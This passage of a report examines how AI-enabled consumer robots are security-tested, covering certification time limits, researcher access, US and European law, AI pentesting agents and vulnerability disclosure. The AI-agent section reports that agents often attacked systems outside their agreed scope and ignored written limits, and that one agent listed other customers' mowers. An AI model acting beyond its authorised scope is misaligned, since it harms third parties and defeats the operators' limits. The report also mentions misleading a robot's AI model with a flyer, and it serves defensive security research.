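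Even the chip's own protections depend on the robot's manufacturer. A root of trust that can reject altered firmware might have stopped malicious updates on the Ecovacs base stations, but only if Ecovacs had set it up that way. PSA Certified also tells device makers to give each unit its own keys, since shared keys would make a single chip a much more valuable target. A buyer can't tell from the chip's certificate whether the manufacturer followed this advice.

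### Why whole robots are hard to certify

CSPN and BSZ evaluate products rather than just chips, and BSZ accepts embedded devices that connect to a network, which may well include robot vacuums. But a robot can have too many parts for one evaluation. When a product has too many functions or works with many types of phone and computer, ANSSI recommends several evaluations in sequence. The first might cover the robot with one phone app, and a later one might cover the other apps. Each additional evaluation adds cost and delay.

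The cloud service causes a different problem because CSPN assumes that users control the product directly, as ANSSI's *Logiciels déployés sur des infrastructures de cloud computing* points out, whereas a provider runs cloud software for them. ANSSI has therefore defined extra tasks for such software, but the resulting certificate still covers the software and not the provider's service. A manufacturer could pass and later expose its customers through a mistake in running the service.

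The AI model is probably the hardest part to certify. ANSSI's rules don't mention AI, but they exclude technologies for which the agency has no established state of the art. They also exclude biometric authentication and functions that analyse or detect things, such as intrusion detection. The biometric exclusion would apply to a door camera that unlocks for a familiar face. The laboratory could look for ways to break in through the face recognition software, but it couldn't certify that the camera recognises the right person.

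ANSSI suggests that testers assume an attacker already controls any component too complex to evaluate, and check that the rest of the product stays safe. The same approach could work for a robot's model. For the robot dog that reacted to a flyer, a laboratory could assume that someone can mislead the model, and test whether a separate controller stops the dog from punching. This would avoid having to count the model's flaws, although it wouldn't make the model harder to mislead.

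### The case for a fixed limit

In a fixed-time evaluation, the manufacturer knows the laboratory's effort before signing and can plan a product launch around it. PSA Certified argues that 25 days of laboratory work needn't delay a product, because the evaluation can run alongside development. ANSSI and BSI also argue for predictable schedules, and add that short security targets keep the paperwork manageable. All three run fixed-time schemes and so have an interest in presenting them well, but their point about planning is hard to dispute.

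The time needed for certification is less certain than the testing budget. BSI (2025) certified a router from the German manufacturer Lancom on 16 January 2025, six weeks after the laboratory finished its evaluation. Lancom's description of the router's cryptography dates from December 2023, which suggests that the whole process, including preparation, took more than a year. A start-up selling its first robot might find such a long wait difficult, even if the testing takes only 25 person-days.

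Fixed limits also make results easier to compare, since laboratories follow the same method and an agency checks their work. Buyers still need to read what each certificate covers. In the Lancom evaluation, the testers found no exploitable vulnerabilities, but the certificate excludes the router's USB port, its serial port and IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. It also assumes that ordinary users can't touch the router, and a similar assumption would make little sense for a robot vacuum in a family home.

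### Deep flaws and changing firmware

The main argument against a fixed limit is that time may run out before testers reach most of the deep flaws, as it did with the invented device. CSPN scoring makes this worse, because a product can pass with flaws that take too long to exploit. ANSSI warns that an evaluation can't guarantee that a product has no exploitable vulnerabilities.

A certificate also covers only one version of a product. CSPN certificates last three years and the Lancom certificate two, while a robot may get new firmware many times in that period. ANSSI's *Maintien de la confiance, continuité de l'assurance* lets a manufacturer apply to extend a certificate to a changed product, but only within 24 months of certification. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw quickly may therefore sell uncertified firmware, at least for a while.

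If someone finds a vulnerability in a certified product, ANSSI can suspend the certificate. The applicant then has up to a month to propose a remedy and three more to carry it out, and ANSSI has another month to decide whether the remedy worked. Users could remain exposed for up to five months. BSI puts some continuing duties on the manufacturer. Lancom, for example, must keep an address for vulnerability reports, examine them promptly and give users free fixes.

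The best test of these schemes would be to compare how often serious flaws are later found in certified products and in similar products that were never certified. ANSSI's procedure covers how to suspend a certificate but includes no figures on how often this happens. The applicant also decides whether to publish the certification report, so a list of public certificates wouldn't show everything the laboratories had tested. Researchers may also look harder at products advertised as secure, which the comparison would need to take into account.

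### Using both kinds of testing

Without such figures, the choice depends mostly on which part of the device is being tested. A fixed-time evaluation suits hardware and firmware that change slowly, particularly if customers want an independent verdict. Open-ended testing suits a cloud service better, because the manufacturer may change it every week. It also suits the AI model, at least until certifiers agree on how to evaluate one. ANSSI lets an applicant pay a laboratory to develop a method for a new technology, but a small robot maker probably won't want to pay for that alone.

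A manufacturer with 60 person-days might spend 25 on a fixed-time evaluation of a robot vacuum, its base station and one phone app. It could keep 20 for open-ended testing of the cloud service and 15 for major firmware updates. If the product used cryptography for its essential security functions, as most connected robots probably do, CSPN would normally add ten person-days to the evaluation, leaving 25 for the other work.

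The open-ended part needs a limit too, because testers who charge by the day have little financial reason to stop. The contract could set a maximum and require both sides to review the findings every five person-days. If the testers have found nothing new but still have promising parts to examine, the manufacturer can move the remaining days to those parts. If they have just got into the cloud service, stopping on schedule would waste much of the work it took to get in.

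## Getting access to the device and permission to test it

An independent researcher has to spend part of the audit getting into the device and needs to know which tests are legal. The owner of a robot vacuum has far more freedom to test the vacuum than to test the cloud service behind it, even though a single command may pass through both.

### Preparing a device for testing

Most of the preparation consists of working out things the manufacturer already knows.

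| What an outside tester has to do | What the manufacturer could supply instead |
|---|---|
| Buy a unit, and spares in case one breaks | Units on loan, and a way to restore a damaged one |
| Copy the firmware, often from a locked chip | The firmware, its source code, or debug access, which lets a tester watch and control the software as it runs |
| Take the phone app apart to learn what commands it sends | The app's source code or a list of its commands |
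| Record the radio traffic and work out its format | Documents on the radio protocol, and keys for a test unit |
| Work out how the cloud service recognises owners and devices | Test accounts on a separate copy of the service |
| Guess what the AI model receives and what its output controls | A description of the model's inputs and outputs, and a way to feed it recorded images |

Just getting a working device to test can take a lot of effort, as xdavidhu (2026) describes in *Running Tesla Model 3's Computer on My Desk Using Parts From Crashed Cars*. xdavidhu wanted to look for flaws in a Tesla, whose Autopilot driver assistance depends on AI models, without buying a whole car. Salvage companies listed the car's computer for $200 to $300, and a screen cost $175, but nobody sold the cable that connects them. A similar BMW cable didn't fit, and an attempt to join the cut wires by hand burned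 out a chip. xdavidhu ordered a second computer, took the first to a repair shop, and finally bought an entire dashboard wiring harness for $80 to get the one cable.

Tesla made this easier by publishing wiring diagrams for its cars, which showed where to connect the power and gave the part number of the harness. If Tesla had lent out a working test bench, there would have been no need to buy parts.

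### What the lost days cost

The hypothetical device with 30 flaws gives a rough idea of how much testers lose if they spend five days getting access and then find flaws at the same rates as before.

| Person-days in the audit | Days spent on access | Easy flaws found | Moderate and deep flaws found | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
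| 25 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |

When the testers lose five days of the ten-day audit to getting access, they find a quarter fewer flaws overall and nearly half as many of the moderate and deep ones. Losing five days of the 25-day audit reduces their findings by only 6%. Help with access is therefore most useful when the audit is short.

The table probably understates the loss because black-box testers also tend to find flaws more slowly once they have access, as the Windows study suggested. If missing documents halved every discovery rate on the invented device, the five remaining days would yield about 6.1 flaws, about half the original 12.4. The halving is an assumption, and measuring the real effect would require giving similar teams the same robot and giving the documents to only some of them.

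Work on getting access to a device isn't always wasted, because the way in can itself be a vulnerability. Tesla locks debug access to the unit that connects its cars to the mobile network, to keep attackers out of cars on the road. In *Technical Advisory*, Plaskett and Hudson (2025) reported a way past the lock that gave them full control of the unit. They rated the risk as medium because an attacker would need physical access to the hardware.

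### The vacuum that stopped working

Manufacturers can also take access away. In 2025 the electronics site Hackaday retold the story of Harishankar, who noticed that his iLife A11 robot vacuum kept sending data to outside servers. After he blocked one of the addresses, the vacuum ran normally for a few days and then wouldn't turn on. He sent it in under warranty, and the company found nothing wrong and returned it. It worked for a few days and then stopped working again. This happened several times until the company refused to service it.

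Harishankar then opened the vacuum and found that it had received a shutdown command after it stopped sending data. It worked at the service centre because it could send data again there.

Hackaday relied on Harishankar's account and did not include a response from the company. The command may have come from an automatic rule, and several brands use the same internal parts, so it isn't clear which company was responsible. Harishankar was not conducting a security audit, but testers routinely block or record a device's traffic, and a team that did so with this vacuum might have spent days looking for a hardware fault. A tester can reduce the risk by copying the firmware before changing the network connection and keeping a second, unmodified unit for comparison.

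### Tesla's registered researchers

Tesla offers researchers some protection against losing their device. According to its *Product Security* page, people can register themselves as good-faith researchers and register a car for research. If their work breaks the car's software, Tesla says it will make reasonable efforts to restore it as a gesture of goodwill, but it may limit the number of repairs and doesn't pay for towing. Software changes don't void the warranty on a registered car, but the warranty won't cover damage the changes cause.

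Tesla also promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police if they follow its rules. They may alter only vehicles that they own or have permission to use, and they must not look at other people's data or make a car unsafe. If a flaw affects anything beyond the registered car, they have seven days to report it. The rules cover only listed components, including the entertainment system, energy products and "Tesla-developed" control units. The list doesn't name the Autopilot computer or its AI models, although the computer could count as one of those control units.

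Researchers who find a way to take full control of a Tesla's entertainment system can get a permanent login certificate for their own car. According to *Tesla Rewards Security Researchers With Root SSH Access* (2026), a post by the Tesla accessory seller Basenor, the certificate works only on that car's hardware and over a local cable, but it keeps working after Tesla fixes the original flaw. The certificate doesn't help newcomers, who must break in on their own before they qualify.

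The security firm Synacktiv (2023) shows what a team can do with such access. After a 2022 hacking contest, Tesla gave Synacktiv's researchers login keys for their own units. The researchers used the keys to run a debugger, which pauses software and shows what it is doing, on the entertainment system. In 2023 they combined three exploits to get from a Bluetooth connection to the network that carries commands inside the car. InsideEVs' *Tesla Model 3 Compromised In Under Two Minutes At Hacking Contest* reports that this won them $250,000.

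The keys don't fully explain the team's results, because the team was already skilled enough to earn the keys. Tesla's overall totals don't show how much the keys helped either. An older copy of Tesla's reward page lists 510 rewarded vulnerabilities, but the programme also covers websites and phone apps.

### Apple's research phones

Apple has run a programme for iPhone researchers for several years and has published some results, though the iPhone isn't an AI device because it doesn't need an AI model to function.

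The Security Research Device is an iPhone that lets researchers control many of its protections. Apple lets participants run any tools they like and change the kernel, the core of the operating system. On an ordinary phone, researchers may need an unfixed flaw to get the same access. They could lose that access if they report the flaw and Apple fixes it, which gives them a reason to keep it secret. The research phone removes that reason because researchers keep their access after updates.

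Apple reported in August 2023 that participants had found 130 serious vulnerabilities since 2019 and had received credit for 37 CVE identifiers in the previous six months. Apple had paid for more than 100 of their reports, with a median reward of nearly $18,000. These figures show that skilled people use the phones to find serious flaws, but not how many of those flaws they would have found without the phones, since Apple chooses participants mainly for their record of finding flaws.

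Apple lends the phone under strict conditions, for 12 months at a time. It must stay on the participant's premises, and only people Apple has authorised may use it. Participants must promptly report any flaw they use it to find or confirm. When the programme opened in 2020, they also couldn't discuss a flaw with others until a publication date, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program* (2020). Critics objected that this removed the pressure of an outside deadline, as Afifi-Sabet reported in *Apple's new iPhone bug-hunting scheme branded a "poison pill"*. Apple's public guidelines for 2026 keep the duty to report but don't mention a ban on discussion.

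### A copy of the cloud for researchers

Apple's other programme, for its Private Cloud Compute service, is closer to what a robot maker would need. The service handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, much as a robot's cloud service may interpret speech or images. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools that let anyone run the server software on a recent Mac with enough memory. Researchers can modify it, debug it and send requests to demonstration models. Apple also released a security guide and the source code of some important components, and offered rewards of up to $1 million.

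The tools have led to at least one significant find. A researcher known as Drinor found that a server could write files outside their intended folder during startup. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, an attacker could use this to redirect records about people's AI requests, such as prompt length. A server altered in this way could still pass the check meant to prove that it runs approved software. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a severity of 6.5 and a fix.

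Drinor did all the testing in Apple's research environment and never accessed a server with real users' data. Apple paid $150,000, the highest reward it had listed for an attack that could steal user data from a privileged position on the network. Before Apple released the environment, an outsider would have had trouble even examining this software.

Parts of the system remained closed. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on the phone to assess its privacy and opened interfaces that Apple hadn't made public. In June 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises research tools for the new version and access to live servers in a research mode.

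### Why manufacturers hold back

Manufacturers worry about trade secrets, copying and misuse. A robot's firmware may contain an AI model that cost more to develop than the rest of its software, and a competitor who extracts the firmware may get the model too. In *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, researchers acknowledge that Tesla's hardware protection keeps its code and models from competitors, but add that it also prevents outsiders from getting camera recordings that could help explain crashes.

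The programmes at Apple and Tesla suggest that a manufacturer can give researchers considerable access without revealing its secrets. Apple's source code comes with a limited-use licence, and researchers work with demonstration models. A robot maker could likewise give testers debug access to the motors and radio while keeping its navigation model encrypted. Encryption would protect the model from copying but make its flaws harder to study.

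Misuse is harder to rule out, since a dishonest participant could sell a flaw to criminals. Apple reduces this risk by choosing participants and keeping ownership of the phones. But refusing access doesn't remove the risk. The Autopilot researchers extracted code and user data anyway, by interfering with the computer's power supply. An attacker can spend months on such work if the result is valuable enough, while an independent researcher with ten days may give up.

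Cost is a better objection for a small company. A separate copy of the cloud service takes money to build and staff to maintain. But the company probably already has a protocol document and a file that restores a broken unit, because its own engineers need them.

### What US law allows

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Firmware is such a work, so copying it from a locked chip could break the law even if the tester owns the robot. *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, a U.S. Copyright Office regulation, makes an exception for good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device. The tester must work in a setting designed to avoid harm, so someone testing a robot mower might remove the blades first. The findings must also be used mainly to make that type of device, or its users, safer.

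The exemption is temporary, and the government reconsiders it every three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research. On 28 October 2026, the office proposed renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). If the proposal is adopted, testers will have the exemption until October 2030.

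It is less certain how far the exemption covers research on AI models. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. An official explained that the research "simply is not within the scope" of the copyright rule and that the refusal wasn't a judgement on the research itself. The existing exemption covers security flaws. It would probably apply to someone who unlocks a robot dog to study why a flyer makes it punch, since an attacker could use the flyer. But it might not apply to someone who unlocks a door camera to find out whether it recognises some groups of people less reliably.

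The copyright exemption also gives no protection under other laws. The most important is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to computers without authorisation. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under this act for good-faith security research, which it defined in much the same way as the copyright exemption. The department can change this policy without a vote in Congress. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a manufacturer can still sue. Tesla, however, says it considers registered researchers who follow its rules to be authorised under the act, and that it won't bring DMCA claims against them if they stay within its limits on which code they access.

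Licence agreements can be another obstacle, because many forbid customers to reverse-engineer software. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* waive that ban for good-faith work within its bug bounty, but other manufacturers may not offer such a waiver.

### Reforms in Europe

Some European countries have changed the law. Since February 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in Belgian organisations' systems without asking first. They must not intend to cause harm, must do no more than they need to, and must report what they find to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent to publish.

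Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers must report a flaw immediately and, within ten days of the fix, delete any data they obtained. They can't seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay, which could discourage people who hope for a reward.

Both countries protect some tests on a live service that a US researcher could carry out without legal risk only with the operator's permission. But each country's protection covers only prosecution in that country. If a Belgian researcher buys a vacuum from a Chinese company whose cloud service runs in Germany, Belgian law can't stop Chinese or German prosecutors from bringing charges.

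### One's own robot and everyone else's

The US copyright exemption lets researchers break digital locks on a device they lawfully acquired, but on someone else's computer they need permission from its owner or operator. A robot vacuum's owner can therefore open its firmware at home, but needs permission to test the cloud service or other people's vacuums connected to it.

The most serious cloud flaws are on the wrong side of this line, because they let one customer reach another customer's device. A researcher can limit the harm to other people by demonstrating such a flaw with two units and two accounts, as the Shark researcher did, but this doesn't give the researcher permission to use the service in a way the operator never intended. Counting the devices at risk is more delicate. The Shark count relied on replies from other people's vacuums, and a court might treat that differently from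 the researcher's test on his own two.

The count gave SharkNinja and its customers a better idea of how serious the problem was. But a researcher who has shown that one account can control another's vacuum could stop there and ask the manufacturer for the count, which it can produce from its own records without exposing anyone's data. This works only if the manufacturer answers. Manufacturers could avoid most of the risk to customers' data by giving researchers test accounts on a copy of the service that contains only invented customers.

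## Using AI agents to shorten the test

AI agents could do some of the time-consuming work in a short audit. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, such as scanning a network or reading a file, carries it out with ordinary security tools, and uses the result to choose the next one. In March 2026, *Cybersecurity AI*, the study that covered the Hookii mower, reported that an agent found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots in about seven hours. At that rate a manufacturer could test a new robot in an afternoon, but the researchers didn't time the work under controlled conditions.

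### Three robots and 38 flaws

Researchers from Alias Robotics and the security consultancy IOActive tested the mower, a Hypershell exoskeleton whose motors help the wearer walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The study doesn't describe a machine-learning model in any of them, so they may not all be AI devices, but they have the same kinds of radio links and cloud services as AI devices.

The researchers used CAI, an open-source agent from Alias Robotics. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an account by one of the co-authors, they gave it each product's name and access to the robot, but no documentation or earlier research. The agent looked for network and radio interfaces, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, wrote working attacks to confirm its findings. A human operator guided each test and stepped in for safety reasons when testing reached a manufacturer's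 cloud service.

| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii mower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

Many of the serious flaws were simple, such as missing or shared passwords. Every Hookii mower used the same login for the manufacturer's cloud service. Using a default administrator password, the agent listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone in range. An attacker could probably switch off the window cleaner's suction while the device was hanging from a window.

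The total of 38 is somewhat high. Two of the exoskeleton flaws came only from reading the app's code, and the researchers never showed that they could be exploited. One window cleaner flaw appeared only once, and another was a guess based on the chip's usual settings. Two more window cleaner entries concern data protection rather than security. Without these six, 32 remain, and two of the mower's entries describe the same unencrypted connection, which a single change would probably fix.

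### How much time the agent saved

The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours to test the same robots, nearly five times as long. They describe all the durations as approximate. The seven hours cover the time the agent took to confirm most, but not all, of the flaws, and the researchers don't report how many hours the human operators worked.

An independent human team also tested the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. According to the study, three agents working at once could have tested all three robots in roughly three hours, so the longest test probably took about that long. The exoskeleton test would then have taken the agent one to three hours, two to four hours less than the team. The agent may have saved more labour than that, depending on the size of the team, which the study doesn't give.

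Some claims about the study go well beyond these numbers. 33 hours is about four working days, but the study's summary says finding the flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, and IOActive also writes of compressing months of expert analysis into hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since Alias Robotics makes the agent and sells security software for robots, and IOActive sells robot security tests.

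The study also provides little evidence about deep flaws. A person would find a missing password within days anyway, like the ten easy flaws in the invented device with 30 flaws. Olivier Laflamme, who co-wrote the study, spent about three months on Unitree's G1 humanoid robot before he could take it over without a cable, as Paganini reported in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). His attack combined weaknesses in the Bluetooth link, the cloud service, the app and the firmware. He may have spent many of those days on other work, but the difference from an afternoon is still large.

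### Testers with and without AI

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measurement, from an experiment on a computer network. The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one in each pair who could use an AI agent. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. Testers with the agent made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for the others, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen testers with the agent found flaws in the internal part of the network, compared with three of the others.

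The agent was less effective alone. With the same model and time limit, it made 22 valid findings but never got into the internal network. A tester who had no AI earned the highest individual score, which took severity into account.

Testers with AI also tended to attack in the same way. Twelve of the 13 who reached the internal network got in through the same application. Two testers without AI got in through a network gateway that no AI user managed to exploit. *PROBE* found a similar pattern in software, where repeated runs of one model turned up many of the same bugs. An audit that relies on one agent could therefore benefit from a human tester with different habits.

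Agents can also attack systems they have no permission to test. In the experiment, 15 of the 20 testers with AI attacked something outside the agreed scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without. When the target is an AI device, the systems outside that scope may be other customers' robots. In the three-robot study, the agent listed Hookii's connected mowers, not only the one in the laboratory, and the researchers retrieved 20 messages from Hypershell's support mailbox. Owning a robot doesn't give anyone permission to do either.

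Yu and colleagues recommend blocking access to forbidden systems at the network level, because agents sometimes ignored written limits. A tester could connect the robot through a filter that passes traffic only to agreed addresses. Some devices may not work behind such a filter. The iLife vacuum, for example, shut down after its owner blocked one address.

### Which parts of an audit get shorter

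Agents save the most time on reading. Lair (2026) writes in *From AI Agents to RCE* that a security researcher spends most of the day reading code, sometimes thousands of lines to find the few that matter. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents read the firmware of real embedded products. The agents identified the open-source software inside, checked whether its known flaws were still there, and suggested possible new flaws and ways to test for them.

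Agents can also map interfaces quickly. On the window cleaner, CAI took the phone app apart, worked out the format of the robot's Bluetooth commands, and wrote test programs for 16 of them. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* describes an engineer who used an AI model to figure out within hours how three manufacturers' accessories worked. That is only an anecdote, but this kind of work took up much of the access time in black-box audits.

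AI agents don't speed up the physical work. When Bajaj and colleagues let their agent request help, it recommended that they buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, and suggested particular models. Someone also had to handle the equipment. Tests of moving parts need even more care. To check whether a command turns off a window-cleaning robot's suction, a person has to hang the robot where it can fall safely and put it back after each attempt.

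Running a copy of the firmware on an ordinary computer would avoid some of this work. But firmware is closely tied to its hardware and often won't run reliably anywhere else, according to *ReproBench* (2026). *FirmPilot* (2026) uses agents to recreate the environment that firmware needs to run, and its evaluation covered 10,033 firmware images. If this becomes routine, testers will need fewer physical units to find software flaws.

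The parts of an audit that an agent doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save. Suppose a ten-day audit of a robot vacuum includes six days of mapping, reading and drafting tests, two days of getting access and setting up safely, and two days of confirming findings. If an agent makes the first part five times faster, the audit still takes 5.2 days, because the other two parts still take four.

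| Work | Days without an agent | Days with an agent | Days with an agent and three times as many findings to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, reading and drafting tests | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Getting access and setting up safely | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Confirming findings | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

Even an infinitely fast agent would leave four days of work. The last column is based on the network experiment, in which testers with AI submitted 411 possible findings for checking and the others submitted 139. If the team had that many to confirm, it would find far more flaws but finish less than a day sooner. The numbers of days are invented, and a real audit could divide its time quite differently.

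None of the device studies from the second half of 2026 provides real figures for such a table. *VEXAIoT* (2026) tested agents on practice systems with deliberate flaws, so its results are weak evidence about products on sale. *Mjolnir* (2026) is closer to real products, and its agents found previously unknown bugs in the firmware and chip designs of roots of trust, the security components that PSA Certified evaluates. The agents used each project's own security requirements and test tools, which suggests that white-box access remains valuable when agents do the searching. But the bugs they found don't show how many days of human work they replaced.

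### Confirming what an agent reports

An agent can describe a flaw convincingly and still be wrong. In one of the firmware images that Bajaj and colleagues examined, the agent found blank encryption keys and reported a Bluetooth vulnerability. The researchers then had it check the device's radio traffic and learned that the device never used that code, which they could not have established from the firmware alone.

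Running an attack doesn't always show whether a flaw is real either. The same researchers' agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, each with a test attack they had tried on a local copy. Many of these reports were still false alarms. Some attacks worked only because the copy lacked a protection that the real system had, and others retrieved data that the user was already allowed to see. Testers could get similar false alarms with a robot if they switch off a safety feature to make the robot easier to study.

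*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes a stricter check. The attack must work on the vulnerable version, a harmless input of the same kind must not have the same effect, and the attack must fail on a fixed version. A separate organisation repeats the test, and a person approves the report before it goes out. For the window cleaner, testers would show that the attack command stops the suction, that an ordinary command doesn't, and that the attack fails on new firmware.

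The last step requires a fixed version, which outsiders don't have if the manufacturer won't produce one. Syed and Khan would still let researchers send a private report without it. Their system accepted all 25 valid test cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones. Because they wrote the cases themselves, this shows that the software enforces its rules but doesn't show that the rules would catch most false reports from real agents.

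Confirmation may get easier as agents improve. Bajaj and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for their firmware work, and stronger models have appeared since. *SoK* reports that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These were software flaws, which testers can usually check by running the program. In the network experiment, which used a cheaper model, reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings that testers submitted with AI help and about 19% of those submitted without it. The difference was modest, so most of the extra checking came from the larger number of reports.

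### Hypershell's refusal

In the three-robot study, the researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers. They had found 12 flaws in Hypershell's machine, which moves its wearer's legs, but the company replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The study doesn't report what Hookii or HOBOT answered.

IOActive sees little improvement since its 2017 robot research, when four of six manufacturers responded. Two of them promised fixes but never delivered them, and one flaw took more than a year to patch. The new study presents Hypershell's refusal as part of a pattern among East Asian manufacturers. One quoted refusal is weak evidence for that, and Unitree, which is also Chinese, replied to Laflamme about the Go2 within a day.

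The researchers decided not to request CVE identifiers for any of the 38 flaws. They argue that the CVE system mostly gives researchers something to put on their record and does little to get products fixed. They also note that the US vulnerability database left 93.4% of newly submitted entries unanalysed for months in 2024, and that the CVE programme nearly lost its funding in 2025.

Leaving out the identifiers was probably a mistake. An identifier is useful even before anyone at the US database analyses the flaw. For one of the G1 flaws, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the affected firmware versions, the type of flaw and its severity, so an owner can check whether a particular robot is at risk. A Hookii owner would have to come across the study to learn the same. Since the study already lists all 38 flaws in public, leaving out the identifiers mainly makes the flaws harder for owners,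 shops and security tools to track, and doesn't hide them from attackers.

Alias Robotics was also unusually well placed to provide CVE identifiers. It has been able to assign them itself since February 2020 and had issued more than 30 by June 2021, according to the CVE Program's *Our CVE Story From Robot Security Research to Managing Robot Vulnerabilities* (2021). Spain's cybersecurity agency has supervised this work since September 2021 (INCIBE, 2021). GCVE's *CVE-2020-10275* (2020) shows that Alias assigned an identifier to a flaw in another company's robot. The same entry still lists Alias as an authority, but its scorecard for Alias shows no new records in the latest 180 days it covers.

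The researchers are right that a CVE identifier doesn't force anyone to fix a flaw. Both G1 flaws have one, and in August 2026 The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed firmware version for either. But a manufacturer that refuses reports is unlikely to publish its own warning, so a CVE record may be the only official notice buyers get.

### Whether testing time still matters

A short audit is no longer much of an excuse for missing simple flaws. In the network experiment, the AI model cost only about 5% of what the testers were paid. A manufacturer can run an agent for days before a launch and, unlike an outsider, can give it the source code. According to *SoK*, three software companies that used AI to scan their own code shipped many times more fixes than before. Maintainers who received bulk reports from outsiders fixed only 5% to 26% of the reported flaws, although the programmes also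 differed in other ways.

Time still limits the search for flaws that involve hardware or several parts of a device at once. Testers now lack robots to test on and people who can confirm the results more than they lack hours for reading code. An audit contract should therefore state the number of person-days, how many units the testers will have, and how many days they can spend confirming results after the agent has finished.

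Faster testing does little for users if the manufacturer is slow. *SoK* examined a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to manufacturers. It found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The agent's claimed saving of 26 hours on the three robots would shorten a wait that long by about 1%. If a company won't take reports at all, as with Hypershell, users wouldn't get a fix any sooner.

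A manufacturer with ten person-days for an audit should first run an agent on its own code and fix what the agent finds. The human testers can then start with the motors, the radio links and the connections between the robot and its cloud service, where they are still hardest to replace. The manufacturer also needs to keep some engineers free, because they will probably have more to repair after an audit than they used to.

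## Reporting a flaw to the manufacturer

Testers usually report a confirmed flaw to the manufacturer privately and agree with the company on when to publish, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Two international standards describe the manufacturer's part in it. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the company's dealings with outsiders, including how it receives reports and publishes warnings. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing a fix.

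### The steps from contact to publication

Laflamme's timeline for the Go2 robot dog includes nearly every step. The dates below are for the second flaw he and Ruikai found, which Unitree later fixed.

| Step | What it involves | What happened with the Go2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the contact | The researcher looks for an address meant for security reports | 29 October 2025: the pair ask Unitree's security mailbox how to report |
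| Send the report | The researcher describes the flaw so that the company can reproduce it | 3 November: they send a video and other evidence |
| Get an acknowledgement | The company confirms that someone has read the report | 7 November: Unitree replies |
| Agree on severity | Both sides settle how bad an attack would be | 18 November: Unitree confirms that the attack works, but the timeline includes no agreed score |
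| Fix | The company writes and releases a repair | 24 February 2026: Unitree releases new firmware |
| Retest | Someone checks that the attack no longer works | The pair did not retest a fix that Unitree mentioned in December |
| Publish | The researcher, the company or both describe the flaw in public | 27 February: Laflamme publishes |

The contact is easiest to find if the manufacturer has a vulnerability disclosure policy, a published statement of how to report flaws and what the reporter can expect. A company can also put a file called security.txt in a standard place on its website, where people and programs know to look. The file must give a contact and an expiry date.

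Ordinary customer support is a poor substitute for an address for security reports, because outside researchers can't check whether support staff pass their reports on. *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025), a survey by the American consumer group Consumer Reports, includes a reply from the bed maker Sleep Number, which had no such address. The company said its support staff passed security concerns to the right teams.

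Researchers should ask for a secure channel before sending any details. On 6 November 2025, someone at a Chinese security laboratory unknowingly shared the confidential Go2 report on X. Laflamme and Ruikai had put it at a private web address that they gave only to Unitree, so they knew which copy had leaked. The post came down the next day, and they moved the conversation from email to the messaging app Telegram.

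### What to put in the report

A good report names the product, its edition and its firmware version, lists the steps of the attack and explains what an attacker could do with it. Even with a video of each attack, Unitree took 11 days to reproduce the first Go2 flaw after the two researchers sent the details, and 15 days to reproduce the second. Reproducing the flaws from a vaguer report would probably have taken longer.

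Reports of flaws in an AI model need more detail, because the model may not react the same way each time. Someone reporting the flyer that made a robot dog raise its fists should include the picture, the distance, the lighting and how many attempts succeeded. Otherwise the manufacturer might try it once, see nothing happen and close the case.

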